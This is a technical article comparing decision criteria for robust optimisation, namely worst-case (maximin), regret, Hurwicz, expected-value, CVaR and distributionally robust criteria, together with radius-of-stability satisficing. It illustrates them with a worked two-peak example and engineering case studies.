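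Restricting the analysis to a small region therefore needs a reason. Sniedovich distinguishes local robustness, which concerns a neighbourhood of a chosen value, from global robustness, which concerns every possible state. An engineer whose workshop keeps to a 2% tolerance has a reason to consider only nearby points. Someone with a poor estimate of an unknown quantity lacks that reason, because the true value may lie far from the estimate, and so needs to justify excluding the other states as well as the neighbourhood's size and centre. This matters for methods such as info-gap theory, which expand a region outwards from an estimate.

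### The case for choosing by the worst outcome

Arguments for the rule may assume that the designer has bounds on the perturbation but no reliable probabilities for it, that good results in some cases do not make up for a bad result in another, that an opponent chooses the perturbation, or that using the design is irreversible.

The maximin rule is easiest to justify when there is an opponent. If someone sees the chosen x and then picks the shift that lowers f most, the worst-case value predicts the actual outcome, so preferring a higher one does not require caution. But heat and ageing are not opponents. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951, in a passage that Sniedovich quotes, that Nature has no motive to reduce anyone's gains. Wald had already conceded this, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature were hostile, because the experimenter does not know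 what Nature has chosen.

Not knowing the probabilities makes averaging hard to justify, but it does not by itself justify maximin, since minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule, described below, need no probabilities either. Complete ignorance is also hard to claim when the radius comes from data. If past records make an engineer sure that the drift never exceeds 0.3, the same records show roughly how often it comes close. A mechanical stop, by contrast, limits the drift without showing how likely smaller drifts are.

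In the two-peak example, Wald's least favourable probabilities put all the weight on shifts of exactly 0.3 in either direction. A max-min designer therefore chooses as if certain that every shift will be of full size, even if measurements suggest that most are below 0.1. Arrow pointed out that no accumulation of observations would change the choice. Evidence can affect it only by adding a state to the set or removing one.

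Good results can make up for bad ones when a company sells thousands of units and cares about total quality, but a spacecraft with one transmitter has no other units to compensate for a bad one. The case for guarding against the worst result is clearer for constraints than for objectives, because a spring that deflects too little has failed, however well the next one works. A designer can require the constraints to hold throughout the region and judge the objective less strictly.

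Irreversible use makes a bad result worse, but the designer can include that in f. If any signal quality below 7.5 destroys the device, f should fall sharply below 7.5. Averaging would then also count against x = 2, unless shifts above 0.25 are very rare. Irreversibility also means that the designer has to choose before the drift, but so does a designer who averages.

Facing an opponent who sees the choice is the only condition that justifies the maximin rule by itself. Otherwise, the designer must lack usable probabilities, be unable to offset a bad result, and care little about how far the result might exceed the guaranteed value.

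The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent make a more modest case in the passages that Sniedovich quotes from their 2007 book *Robustness*, where they use the malevolent opponent to find a lower bound on how well each decision rule performs. A designer could find it useful to know what each peak guarantees and still choose x = 2 for its higher value at small shifts. Sniedovich answers that such bounds leave open the main question of how to combine them with everything else to reach a decision.

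### Objections

Critics usually complain that the rule is too conservative. Sniedovich gives the example of a public facility exposed to natural disasters, with five levels of protection that cost between nothing and 12 million dollars. Full protection costs 12 million in total in every scenario, while the next level down costs 13 million in the worst scenario and 6 million in the other four. The rule therefore selects full protection, and the designer pays 6 million more in four scenarios to save 1 million in the fifth. Sniedovich replies that the extra cost can be seen as an insurance premium, but a buyer of insurance normally considers how likely the disaster is, and the rule does not.

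In the neighbourhood version, the premium, meaning the planned value that the robust choice gives up, is at most L·r, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. This is because the best worst-case value is at most L·r below the nominal maximum, and the robust choice scores at least its worst-case value when there is no shift. In the example, the bound is 3 and the actual loss is 2. A small region and a function that is not too steep therefore cannot produce the extreme results that appear in tables of unrelated scenarios.

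Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, goes further and calls the rule irrational. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so the rule requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi mainly objects that the rule makes a decision depend wholly on an unlikely event, however small its probability. He adds that where the rule leads to sensible decisions, maximising expected utility leads to decisions that are as good or nearly so, and that where the two differ widely, expected utility is always the better guide.

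A defender can reply that Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are rare, whereas the rule is for people who have no such knowledge. This only moves the disagreement. Harsanyi holds the Bayesian view that a rational person under uncertainty maximises expected utility, which takes probabilities for granted, and Wald thought that in many problems no probabilities for the states exist or the experimenter does not know them. (The paper was an attack on the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin in his theory of justice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, reads that quarrel as one about moral ideals more than decision theory, but the job example concerns one person's private choice and applies here directly.)

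Engineers have a more practical reply: leave freak events out of the state set. A 2% tolerance, for example, does not cover someone loading the wrong wire. With the crash removed from the table, the traveller goes to Chicago under the rule. But removing it required a judgement that crashes are too rare to matter, so the designer used probability in choosing the set. The rule then ignores any differences in likelihood among the states in the set and excludes all other states. The switch at r = 2/9 between the two peaks shows how much can depend on the set's boundary.

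Sturt proposes shrinking the state set using knowledge that the data do not contain. For example, a parent company must choose which products a shop will stock, and the sales data fit many models of what customers want. The shop's best past selection earned 21 dollars per customer, and the company doubts that a much better one was possible because the manager knew the customers. Sturt removes every model under which the best possible selection would earn more than some limit, then finds the worst case among the remaining models. Repeating this for every limit lets the company compare the guarantees. If finding the worst state is a convex problem, the largest gain in the guaranteed value equals the gap between the min-max and max-min values.

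In the two-peak example this method does not help, although the gap is 2.3. Finding the worst shift is not a convex problem, because f has a peak in the middle of the region. A designer who knew the shift could always reach 10, so a limit on the best attainable value removes either all the shifts or none.

### Ties between equally good worst cases

Several decisions can share the highest security level, and the rule does not rank them. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, describe this as usual in practice. Their example is a simplified course of radiotherapy, given in two stages of 20 to 40 units each. Two parts of a tumour each need between 50 and 60 units in total, and the doctors learn the exact needs only between the stages. Either part may need 60, so every first dose from 20 to 40 has the same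 worst case, a total of 60. If both parts need only 50, however, a first dose of 25 lets the doctors stop at 50, while a first dose of 35 forces a total of at least 55, because the second stage cannot go below 20. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed share of the total, so a first dose of 25 is never worse than 35 and sometimes better.

The idea of excluding choices like 35 comes from *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014). A solution with the best worst case is Pareto robustly optimal if no other such solution does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, the two peaks have equal worst-case values at r = 2/9. For every smaller shift, x = 2 scores higher, since 10 − 10|u| exceeds 8 − |u| when |u| < 2/9. So x = 7 is not Pareto robustly optimal, and x = 2 is. The comparison requires a common list of states, so it works with shifts but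 not with perturbed points, which differ from one configuration to the next.

For linear problems, Iancu and Trichakis showed that it is enough to take the solutions with the best worst case and maximise the payoff in one further state from the interior of the state set. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) also describes this method. The state without a shift is the natural choice here, and it selects x = 2. Outside linear problems, one extra state may not be enough. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which covers sequential decisions, instead maximises the sum of the payoffs over a list of states. No other solution can do at least as well as the resulting one in every state and better in one, because it would also have the best worst case and its sum would be higher.

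Harsanyi describes another way Rawls broke ties, which was to compare the second-worst positions, then the third-worst, and so on. An interval of shifts, unlike a list of people, generally has no second-worst member.

These repairs apply only to exact ties. At r = 0.23, x = 7 guarantees 0.07 more than x = 2, so the rule selects x = 7 even though x = 2 is better for every shift up to 0.22.

### Regret, Hurwicz's rule and maxmin expected utility

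The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to judge a decision by regret, the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same state:

R(x, s) = max over y of p(y, s) − p(x, s).

The decision-maker then picks the x whose largest regret is smallest. In the running example this gives the same answer as max-min. The best attainable value is 10 whatever the shift, so the largest regret is 10 − V(x), which is 3 for x = 2 and 2.3 for x = 7. The rules can differ when the best attainable value depends on the state. Suppose there are no shifts, but the narrow peak may reach 10 or 7.5. Max-min gives x = 7, which guarantees 8. Minimax regret gives x = 2, because its largest regret is 0.5, compared with 2 for x = 7.

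Regret depends on which other options are available, a weakness that max-min does not share. Suppose we add a third option that scores 11 if the narrow peak is low and 0 if it is high. Its largest regret is 10, so the regret rule would not choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of x = 2 to 3.5 and that of x = 7 to 3, so the choice switches from x = 2 to x = 7. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (2025) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It maximises the worst-case share of the best attainable value in problems where the weights of several criteria are unknown. In the running example, the worst-case share is 0.7 for x = 2 and 0.77 for x = 7.

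Leonid Hurwicz's rule, from a discussion paper of the same year, 1951, combines the worst and best payoffs of each decision, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for pessimism:

H(x) = α · min over s of p(x, s) + (1 − α) · max over s of p(x, s).

With α = 1 this is Wald's rule. With r = 0.3, x = 2 scores 10 − 3α and x = 7 scores 8 − 0.3α, so the designer should choose x = 7 only if α is above about 0.74. The rule uses only the two extremes, and nothing in the problem determines α.

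Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, published in 1989, takes the worst case over a set C of probability distributions for the state. For a perturbed configuration it is

max over x of min over P in C of E_P[f(x + u)],

where E_P is the average when the shifts u follow the distribution P. If C contains every distribution on the shifts up to r, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst shift, and the rule is the same as max-min. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary averaging. Between these extremes a designer can use partial knowledge. Suppose shifts can reach 0.3, but records show that their average size is at most 0.2. Then x = 2 guarantees an average of 8 and x = 7 guarantees 7.8, so the designer should choose x = 2, against the max-min answer. Zhou (2025) uses the same approach for an economic designer who has probabilities for some of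 what people know privately and only a list of possibilities for the rest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms about preferences, and Sniedovich cites this as an example of justifying a worst-case rule in general instead of case by case. Under one axiom, if a person ranks two options equally, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. The coin toss between configurations A and B is consistent with this axiom if the drift cannot depend on how the coin lands.

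## Max-mean and the criteria between the mean and the worst case

If the set of distributions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule contains only one, the designer averages f over the possible shifts and takes the configuration with the highest average. This is the max-mean problem. With u for the shift and P for its probability distribution, the average value of a configuration is

M(x) = E_P[f(x + u)],

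and the task is to find the x with the highest M(x).

Brauße and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that replacing the minimum of f over the stability region with the average turns max-min into max-mean. The search over x stays the same. The minimum depends only on which points the region contains, but the average also depends on how often the system ends up at each of them, so the designer has to supply P.

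Averaging over a region without weights amounts to assuming that all its points are equally likely. This assumption matters, for example, at the edge of the domain. Take the objective g(x) = x on [0, 10] again, with r = 0.3 and x = 10. The average over the clipped region, from 9.7 to 10, is 9.85. But if shifts are uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 and a mechanical stop blocks every upward shift, half of the units sit at exactly 10 and the average is 9.925. The worst case is 9.7 in both cases.

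### The two peaks under uniform shifts

Suppose that every shift between −r and r is equally likely. The average size of a shift is then r/2, and since f falls in proportion to the shift on both peaks, the averages are

M(2) = 10 − 5r and M(7) = 8 − r/2.

The first formula holds for r up to about 0.64, where the region reaches the valley. The two are equal when 2 = 4.5r, so r = 4/9, or about 0.44. The max-mean choice is x = 2 below that radius and x = 7 above it.

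The max-min choice switches at r = 2/9, half the radius at which the average-based choice switches (4/9), because the average loss at radius r equals the worst loss at radius r/2. Between these radii the two criteria therefore give different peaks. At r = 0.3, the peak at x = 2 has an average of 8.5 and a worst case of 7, while the broad peak at x = 7 has an average of 7.85 and a worst case of 7.7. Moving to the broad peak lowers the average by 0.65 and raises the worst case by 0.7.

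For other distributions, the max-mean choice depends only on the average size of the shift, as long as the shifts stay on the slopes of the peaks. The choice is x = 2 if that average is below 2/9 and x = 7 if it is above.

With many settings, the effect of assuming uniformly distributed shifts depends strongly on the shape of the region. Suppose two cone-shaped peaks in d settings have the same heights and slopes as before, and shifts are spread uniformly over a Euclidean ball of radius r. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, and the average distance from the centre is r·d/(d + 1). With 20 settings, the max-mean choice switches from one peak to the other at a radius of about 0.233, almost the same as for max-min.

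In a box, the two criteria give different values. In the earlier example with 20 settings and r = 0.3, the worst loss is 6. If the 20 errors are independent and uniform, the average loss is 3, and the loss exceeds 4 in only about 1 case in 200.

Because the lowest value in a region cannot exceed the average, V(x) ≤ M(x) for every x. The best average is therefore at least y*, and it cannot exceed the nominal maximum. But M(x) can be higher than f(x) at individual points. For example, at the bottom of the valley near x = 2.64, f(x) is about 3.6 and M(x) is about 4.5 with r = 0.3, because every shift raises the value.

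### Quantiles and the average of the worst cases

Several criteria use the probabilities but give more weight to bad outcomes than the mean does. One is value at risk, a term from finance for a quantile of the results. For a share α between 0 and 1, the value at risk of a configuration is the value that f falls below in a share α of cases. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of f over those worst cases. Inatsu (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty*, defines both this way for objectives where higher is better. Papers that minimise losses usually give 1 − α instead, so their "95% CVaR" is the average over the worst 5%.

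With r = 0.3 and uniform shifts, f is spread evenly between 7 and 10 at x = 2 and between 7.7 and 8 at x = 7. The value at risk is 7 + 3α at x = 2 and 7.7 + 0.3α at x = 7. CVaR, the average of f over the values up to the value at risk, is 7 + 1.5α at x = 2 and 7.7 + 0.15α at x = 7.

| Criterion at r = 0.3 | x = 2 | x = 7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 7 | 7.7 | x = 7 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.1 | 7.3 | 7.73 | x = 7 |
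| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 7.15 | 7.72 | x = 7 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.4 | 8.2 | 7.82 | x = 2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.76 | x = 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | 7.9 | 7.79 | x = 2 |
| Mean | 8.5 | 7.85 | x = 2 |

The CVaR values are equal when 1.35α = 0.7, so the broad peak is better for α below about 0.52 and the narrow peak is better above it. A designer who is unsure of the exact α can still choose the broad peak under CVaR if α is below a half. CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches 0 and equals the mean at α = 1. Under value at risk, the better peak changes at an α of about 0.26.

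Value at risk and CVaR can differ far more than in the table, because value at risk does not depend on how bad the results beyond the threshold are. Suppose the machine jams, and f drops to 0, whenever a shift from x = 2 exceeds 0.28, which happens in 1 case in 15. The value at risk for α = 0.1 is still 7.3, but CVaR falls from 7.15 to about 2.4. The mean is still about 8.03, compared with 7.85 at x = 7, so a max-mean designer would still prefer x = 2 despite the jams.

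Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H∞ control under stochastic requirements*, give this sensitivity to severity as one of two reasons for preferring CVaR to a quantile. The other is that CVaR is easier to optimise. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is itself the solution of a simple problem. For an objective to be maximised, it is

CVaR(x) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[max(z − f(x + u), 0)] }.

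The expression in braces is a threshold z minus 1/α times the average shortfall below z. For x = 2 and α = 0.5, the best z is 8.5 and the average shortfall is 0.375, so the expression equals 8.5 − 0.375/0.5 = 7.75, in agreement with 7 + 1.5α. A designer can therefore search for x and z together and replace the expectation with an average over random samples. However, only the worst share of the samples is informative about CVaR, or about 500 out of 10,000 when α = 0.05.

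### Distributionally robust optimisation

The criteria so far treat P as known. Distributionally robust optimisation applies maxmin expected utility, usually to all the distributions within some distance of a best estimate, so the designer must specify how wrong the estimate may be.

Suppose the estimated distribution of shifts is uniform up to 0.3, but a share q of the probability may belong on other shifts within that range. The worst reallocation moves this share from the smallest shifts to 0.3. This lowers the average at x = 2 from 8.5 to 8.5 − 3q + 1.5q², and at x = 7 from 7.85 to 7.85 − 0.3q + 0.15q². The better choice is x = 2 until q reaches about 0.28, and the broad peak at x = 7 after that.

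Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure robustness by the initial rate of such a fall, which they call worst-case sensitivity. For reallocations of this kind it equals the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which is 3 at x = 2 and 0.3 at x = 7. They show that, when the set is small, the distributionally robust problem is approximately a trade-off between the average and this sensitivity. They recommend plotting the average against the sensitivity and choosing the size of the set from the plot. The common alternative is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, but they see no reason why that confidence level should lead to good decisions.

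CVaR is also a distributionally robust criterion. It is the worst average of f over all distributions that make no group of shifts more than 1/α times as likely as P does. The worst of these distributions puts all its probability on the worst share α of cases. With α = 0.5 and a rough estimate of P, a designer therefore has a guarantee that holds even if the worst shifts are up to twice as common as estimated.

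### Limits on the drop

A designer can also keep the nominal value as the objective and limit how far it may fall, for example by maximising f(x) among configurations where f(x) − V(x) is at most D. At r = 0.3 the drop is 3 at x = 2 and 0.3 at x = 7, so any D from 0.3 to just under 3 gives the broad peak. Like any criterion that only rewards small variation, such a limit can reject the better design. If the only alternative to x = 2 were a configuration that always scored 6, a limit of 1 would force the designer to take it, although x = 2 never scores less than 7.

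Maximising the mean subject to a floor on V(x) avoids the problem. A floor of 7.5 gives x = 7, and a floor of 7 gives x = 2. The floor can also apply to CVaR. *Risk-averse design optimization with CVaR constraints via multifidelity tail-region correction* (2026) formulates engineering design in this way, with mass, volume or cost as the objective and a separate CVaR limit on each response of the structure. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* uses CVaR as a substitute for the probability of failure. This substitution is conservative, because if the average of the worst 5% of results is at least the required value, the best of those results is too, so f falls short of the requirement in at most 5% of cases.

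### How researchers have used mean objectives

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidates through selection and random variation. *A Novel Dual-Stage Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Robust Solutions* (2024) describes the usual way to find robust solutions with them, which is to optimise the average of the objective over points in each candidate's neighbourhood. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) lists the alternatives in the field, including the worst score, the smallest variation and the largest disturbance that a candidate tolerates.

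Evolution strategies perturb a set of parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that score well. They maximise the average score over the perturbations, even when robustness is not the goal. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports that, with large perturbations, such a search passed over small local peaks in a test landscape because the peaks added little to the average.

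Weichert, Kister and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* that the average is also the most common way to handle uncertain inputs in Bayesian optimisation, and that it makes a broad optimum a more likely result than a narrow one. This is usually true, but for the two-peak function max-mean still gives the narrow peak at r = 0.3. Kinnunen and colleagues object that a good average does not guarantee that the result stays above any particular threshold.

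Search effort is not a strong reason to prefer one criterion over another. Inatsu proves a bound on the expected total loss from recommending suboptimal configurations during a Bayesian search. The bound is the same for the mean, the worst case, value at risk and CVaR, provided the experimenter can set the disturbances during the search.

Engineers also use mean objectives. *Multimode grating couplers via foundry-compliant inverse design* (2026) optimises a component that passes light into and out of a chip. Etching can leave all its features slightly too wide or too narrow, so at each step the optimiser scored the planned shape, an over-etched one and an under-etched one, and maximised the weighted mean of the three scores. The resulting design lost 5% of its peak efficiency under planned conditions and performed about 25% better at an etch error of 10%.

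Gallegos, Laljit and colleagues (2026), in *An In-depth Study of Stochastic Stellarator Coil Optimization*, apply the same idea to the magnet coils of stellarators, a type of fusion device in which small coil errors can spoil plasma confinement. They minimised the average magnetic error over random changes in the shape, position, tilt and current of the coils. Their measure of robustness, Q, is the error of the planned coils divided by the average error of the perturbed ones, so a value near 1 means that perturbations do little harm. Compared with ordinary optimisation, Q improved by between 4.5% and 729% across the three stellarators they studied, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the device. A weakness of Q is that it also rises if the error of the planned coils grows while the average error of the perturbed ones stays the same.

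### A controller designed for the worst case and for the worst 5%

Kassarian and colleagues designed a controller for pointing a flexible spacecraft under both a worst-case criterion and CVaR, so their results allow the two criteria to be compared. The design problem has 72 adjustable parameters and 43 uncertain mechanical properties. They minimised how strongly the actuators react to sensor noise, while requiring two other losses, one for stability margin and one for speed of response, to stay at or below 1.

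The worst-case design had to meet the two requirements for every possible combination of properties, and the optimiser minimised the highest noise response. In the other design, the requirements and the objective applied to the average over the worst 5% of combinations.

| Loss | Statistic | Worst-case design | CVaR design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise response | Mean | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Noise response | Worst 5% average | 1.10 | 0.74 |
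| Noise response | Worst case | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Stability requirement | Mean | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Stability requirement | Worst 5% average | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Stability requirement | Worst case | 0.93 | 2.05 |

Even in the worst case, the CVaR design reacts about 30% less to noise than the worst-case design. This is possible only because its stability requirement is looser. The worst value for that requirement rises to 2.05, which means a stability margin of about 0.24 instead of the 0.5 the designers wanted.

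That value is rare, since the highest among 10,000 random combinations was 1.58. If more than 0.1% of combinations were worse than that, the chance of 10,000 draws missing all of them would be less than 1 in 20,000. The designers also kept the stability requirement in its worst-case form, searching the whole range of properties for any combination that would make the spacecraft unstable. They relaxed only the performance requirements.

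Kassarian and colleagues did not include a design optimised for the mean. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) compares average and worst-case costs on a different problem, choosing from 50 items whose costs are uncertain. In one experiment, the expensive items had the most predictable costs. Ordinary robust optimisation came close to the best method on the worst case and the 90% quantile, but did less well on average. A regret-based method did about as well on both of those measures, and in some settings its average cost was lower than that of the solution that ignored uncertainty. How much protection adds to the average cost therefore depends partly on the method, and the mean and the worst case need not conflict.

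### Which criterion fits which use

The mean suits repeated use in which good results offset bad ones. If a company makes 1,000 units at x = 2 with independent shifts, their average value will be within about 0.1 of 8.5, and choosing x = 7 would almost certainly lower the total. This reasoning fails if one miscalibrated machine shifts the whole batch by the same amount, because the 1,000 units then amount to a single draw. In about 26% of such batches the shift exceeds 2/9, and every unit is worse than it would have been at x = 7.

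Repetition favours the worst-case criterion when the units depend on one another. Suppose a device has n channels with independent shifts and works only as well as its weakest channel. The expected value of the weakest channel is 7 + 3/(n + 1) at x = 2 and 7.7 + 0.3/(n + 1) at x = 7. With two channels these are 8 and 7.8, so the narrow peak is better. With three they are 7.75 and 7.775, so the broad peak is slightly better, and its lead grows with each additional channel.

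Medicine has a similar conflict. *Computational design of personalized drugs via robust optimization under uncertainty* (2025) considers pills that should release a drug according to a planned profile. Minimising the worst deviation from the profile may be good for safety, but most manufactured pills could still be far from it, which would make the average deviation large.

For a single irreversible use, the mean is reliable only if f reflects how much each outcome matters. Signal quality and cost usually do not. A designer who cannot assign a value to a disastrous result can use a floor, or CVaR with a small α, and reserve the worst-case criterion for outcomes that must never happen.

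The worst case remains the right criterion when an adversary sees the design and picks the shift. If the adversary can only change how often bad shifts occur, for instance by tampering with a fraction of the units, distributionally robust optimisation fits better.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Max-mean depends on a distribution that designers often estimate from few records, and errors in that estimate can lose more value than the criterion gains. If a designer chooses x = 2 assuming uniform shifts up to 0.3, but the equipment drifts by up to 0.5, the average is 7.5, against 7.75 at x = 7. The estimate can also have the right range but the wrong shape. If a worn part always snaps to one end or the other of its play, every shift is exactly 0.3, and x = 2 averages 7 instead of the expected 8.5. An error in shape doesn't affect a max-min choice made for r = 0.3, which depends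 only on the range, but an error in range would weaken its guarantee too.

Assuming a direction for the perturbation is riskier. If wear is assumed to move the setting upwards by between 0 and 0.3, the best choice is to aim low, at x = 1.85, which raises the average to 9.25. If wear actually moves the setting downwards, x = 1.85 averages 7, while x = 2 would still have averaged 8.5.

A distribution also specifies how errors at different points are correlated, which a radius does not. Gallegos and colleagues had to choose the length over which a random error varies along a coil. Very short lengths made the coils jagged and gave poor optimisation results, while long ones hardly changed the coils' shape. They chose an intermediate length, in line with earlier work. They also set the size of the errors separately for the optimisation and the test, to see how a design performs when the errors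 in use differ in size from those it was optimised for.

Estimating CVaR requires an accurate model of the tail, the part of a distribution with the least data. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an artificial loss that has a narrow ridge of bad results. A statistical model based on a smoother function fitted most of the data well but missed the ridge, and using it led to one of the worst designs. Choosing among models by their overall fit does not help, because a model can fit the ordinary results closely and still miss the rare ones.

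Margraf and colleagues' chemical reactor example is a realistic case of the same problem. The cheapest recipes are the most likely to overheat, and the available models come from reactors of other sizes. Cooling becomes less effective as a reactor grows, because its volume increases faster than its surface, so models of small reactors underestimate the risk of overheating in a large one. Margraf and colleagues keep several candidate models, run new tests where their predictions differ, and discard any that don't fit the results. Of the tested designs, they recommend the one with the best worst-case CVaR across the remaining models.

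## Fixing the required value and maximising the tolerated perturbation

With all the criteria so far, the designer fixes a perturbation radius or distribution and then compares the values that configurations reach under it. The designer can instead set a threshold t, the lowest acceptable value, and look for the configuration that can be perturbed furthest before f falls below t.

Herbert Simon, whose paper on rational choice appeared in 1955, coined the term satisficing for accepting any result that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. Often many configurations are good enough, but some are much closer to failure than others. The radius of stability, ρ(x), measures this closeness as the largest r for which f(x′) meets the required value t at every x′ within r of x. A configuration with f(x) < t fails even without perturbation, so it has no radius and we exclude it. The reverse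 problem is to find the x with the largest ρ(x).

### The two peaks with a fixed threshold

At distance d from its top, the narrow peak has height 10 − 10d, so it falls to t at d = (10 − t)/10. The broad peak has height 8 − d and falls to t at d = 8 − t. So for thresholds t from 5 to 8, ρ(2) = (10 − t)/10 and ρ(7) = 8 − t. Above 8, only the narrow peak reaches the threshold.

| Threshold t | ρ at x = 2 | ρ at x = 7 | Better choice |
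|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | none | x = 2 |
| 7.9 | 0.21 | 0.1 | x = 2 |
| 70/9 (about 7.78) | 2/9 | 2/9 | equal |
| 7.7 | 0.23 | 0.3 | x = 7 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | x = 7 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 | x = 7 |

The two radii are equal when 10 − t = 80 − 10t, which gives t = 70/9, and both are then 2/9. The max-min choice also switches at r = 2/9, where both peaks have a worst-case value of 70/9. In the table, the narrow peak tolerates a perturbation of 0.3 at t = 7 and the broad peak does so at t = 7.7, which are their worst-case values at r = 0.3.

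### Why the two problems share their answers

The agreement is general. If the region is a closed ball, which includes the points at a distance of exactly r, then

V(x; r) ≥ t exactly when ρ(x) ≥ r.

To prove it, suppose first that V(x; r) ≥ t. Then x tolerates radius r, so the largest radius it tolerates, ρ(x), is at least r. Conversely, suppose that ρ(x) ≥ r. The ball of radius r lies inside the ball of radius ρ(x), where f never falls below t, so V(x; r) ≥ t.

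The second half of the proof assumes that a largest tolerated radius exists. Kinnunen and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining ρ(x) as a supremum over open balls, which exclude points at distance exactly r. If f is continuous and X is convex, this makes no difference, because every point at distance r is a limit of closer points where f is at least t. It can matter when the domain has gaps, as with a switch that has whole-number positions and gives an unacceptable result one position away. The current position tolerates every radius below 1, so the supremum is 1, but the closed ball of radius 1 contains the unacceptable position. A radius of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the switch can safely slip by one position.

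It follows that y* at radius r is at least t exactly when some configuration tolerates r at threshold t. A program that solves max-min problems can therefore solve the reverse problem by trying different radii. For t = 7.5, y* is 7.75 at r = 0.25, so the radius can be larger, and 7 at r = 1, so it must be smaller. Narrowing the interval leads to r = 0.5, where y* is exactly 7.5 and x = 7 solves both problems.

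ρ also depends on how the domain's edge is treated. Kinnunen and colleagues require the whole ball to lie inside X, so with t = 5 the best choice is x = 7, with a radius of 3. If regions are clipped at the edge instead, x = 10 is better, with a radius of 6, because f is at least 5 from 4 to 10. But f is exactly 5 at x = 10, so if the threshold rises to 5.1, x = 10 no longer qualifies and the best radius drops to 2.9.

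### Knowing the requirement but not the radius

A designer often knows t from a contract or a regulation but doesn't know r. Kinnunen and colleagues give the example of a subcontractor who must supply a component of a certain durability but can't know how roughly customers will treat it. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025) argue in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* that a threshold is also easier for an expert to set than r, because it is stated in terms of the outcome. A doctor can name an acceptable blood glucose level more easily than the largest error in a patient's estimate of a meal.

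A designer who doesn't know f may choose a threshold that cannot be reached. Saday and colleagues suggest using known limits to avoid this. For example, the accuracy of a machine learning model cannot exceed 1, and if the best existing model reaches 0.97, any threshold up to 0.97 is attainable.

Fixing t removes the need to state the size of the region, but the designer still has to choose its shape. Suppose recipe A stays acceptable when the oven is off by up to 2 degrees and the time by up to 10 minutes, while recipe B allows 5 degrees and 4 minutes. In a box measured in degrees and minutes, A has radius 2 and B has radius 4. If the designer records the time in hours, A has radius 0.17 and B has 0.07, so the ranking reverses. The designer therefore has to decide how many minutes count as much as one degree.

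The radius also depends only on where the value crosses t. At t = 7.5 the reverse problem selects x = 7, although x = 2 would score at least 9 if the shifts never exceeded 0.1. This doesn't matter to a subcontractor whose customer pays the same for any part that passes, but it does matter to someone who would have liked the extra quality and set t only as a minimum.

### Penalising the fall beyond the threshold

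Saday and colleagues call ρ(x) the critical radius and set beside it another measure, the fragility of a configuration. This is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

f(x′) ≥ t − k · d(x, x′) for every x′ in X,

where d is the distance. Where the radius guarantees the full t within a limited region and nothing outside it, a fragility of k guarantees that the shortfall never exceeds k per unit of drift, however large the drift.

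With t = 7.9, the critical radius favours the narrow peak, 0.21 against 0.1, while fragility favours the broad one. Fragility is 7.3 at x = 2, because f drops to about 2.2 only 0.78 away, and 0.99 at x = 7. For t = 7.5 the least fragile configuration is x = 7.22, away from the top of either peak, with k = 0.9. The two ends of the domain, 0 and 10, determine this result, so fragility depends on drifts of 7 units that no workshop would produce. Saday and colleagues offer an intermediate family with a guarantee of t − (k·d)^p. At p = 1 this is fragility, and as p grows the solution approaches the one with the largest critical radius, so a higher p gives more weight to small drifts.

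Their algorithms search for such configurations while an adversary displaces every trial, and the researchers measure the total shortfall below t. For standard smooth models, if the displacements never exceed the best critical radius, the total shortfall of the radius-based search, AdveRS-2, grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average shortfall shrinks to zero. The bound on the fragility-based search's total shortfall does not require this limit on the displacements, but it has an extra term proportional to their total size. Saday and colleagues prove that in some problems no algorithm can avoid this term.

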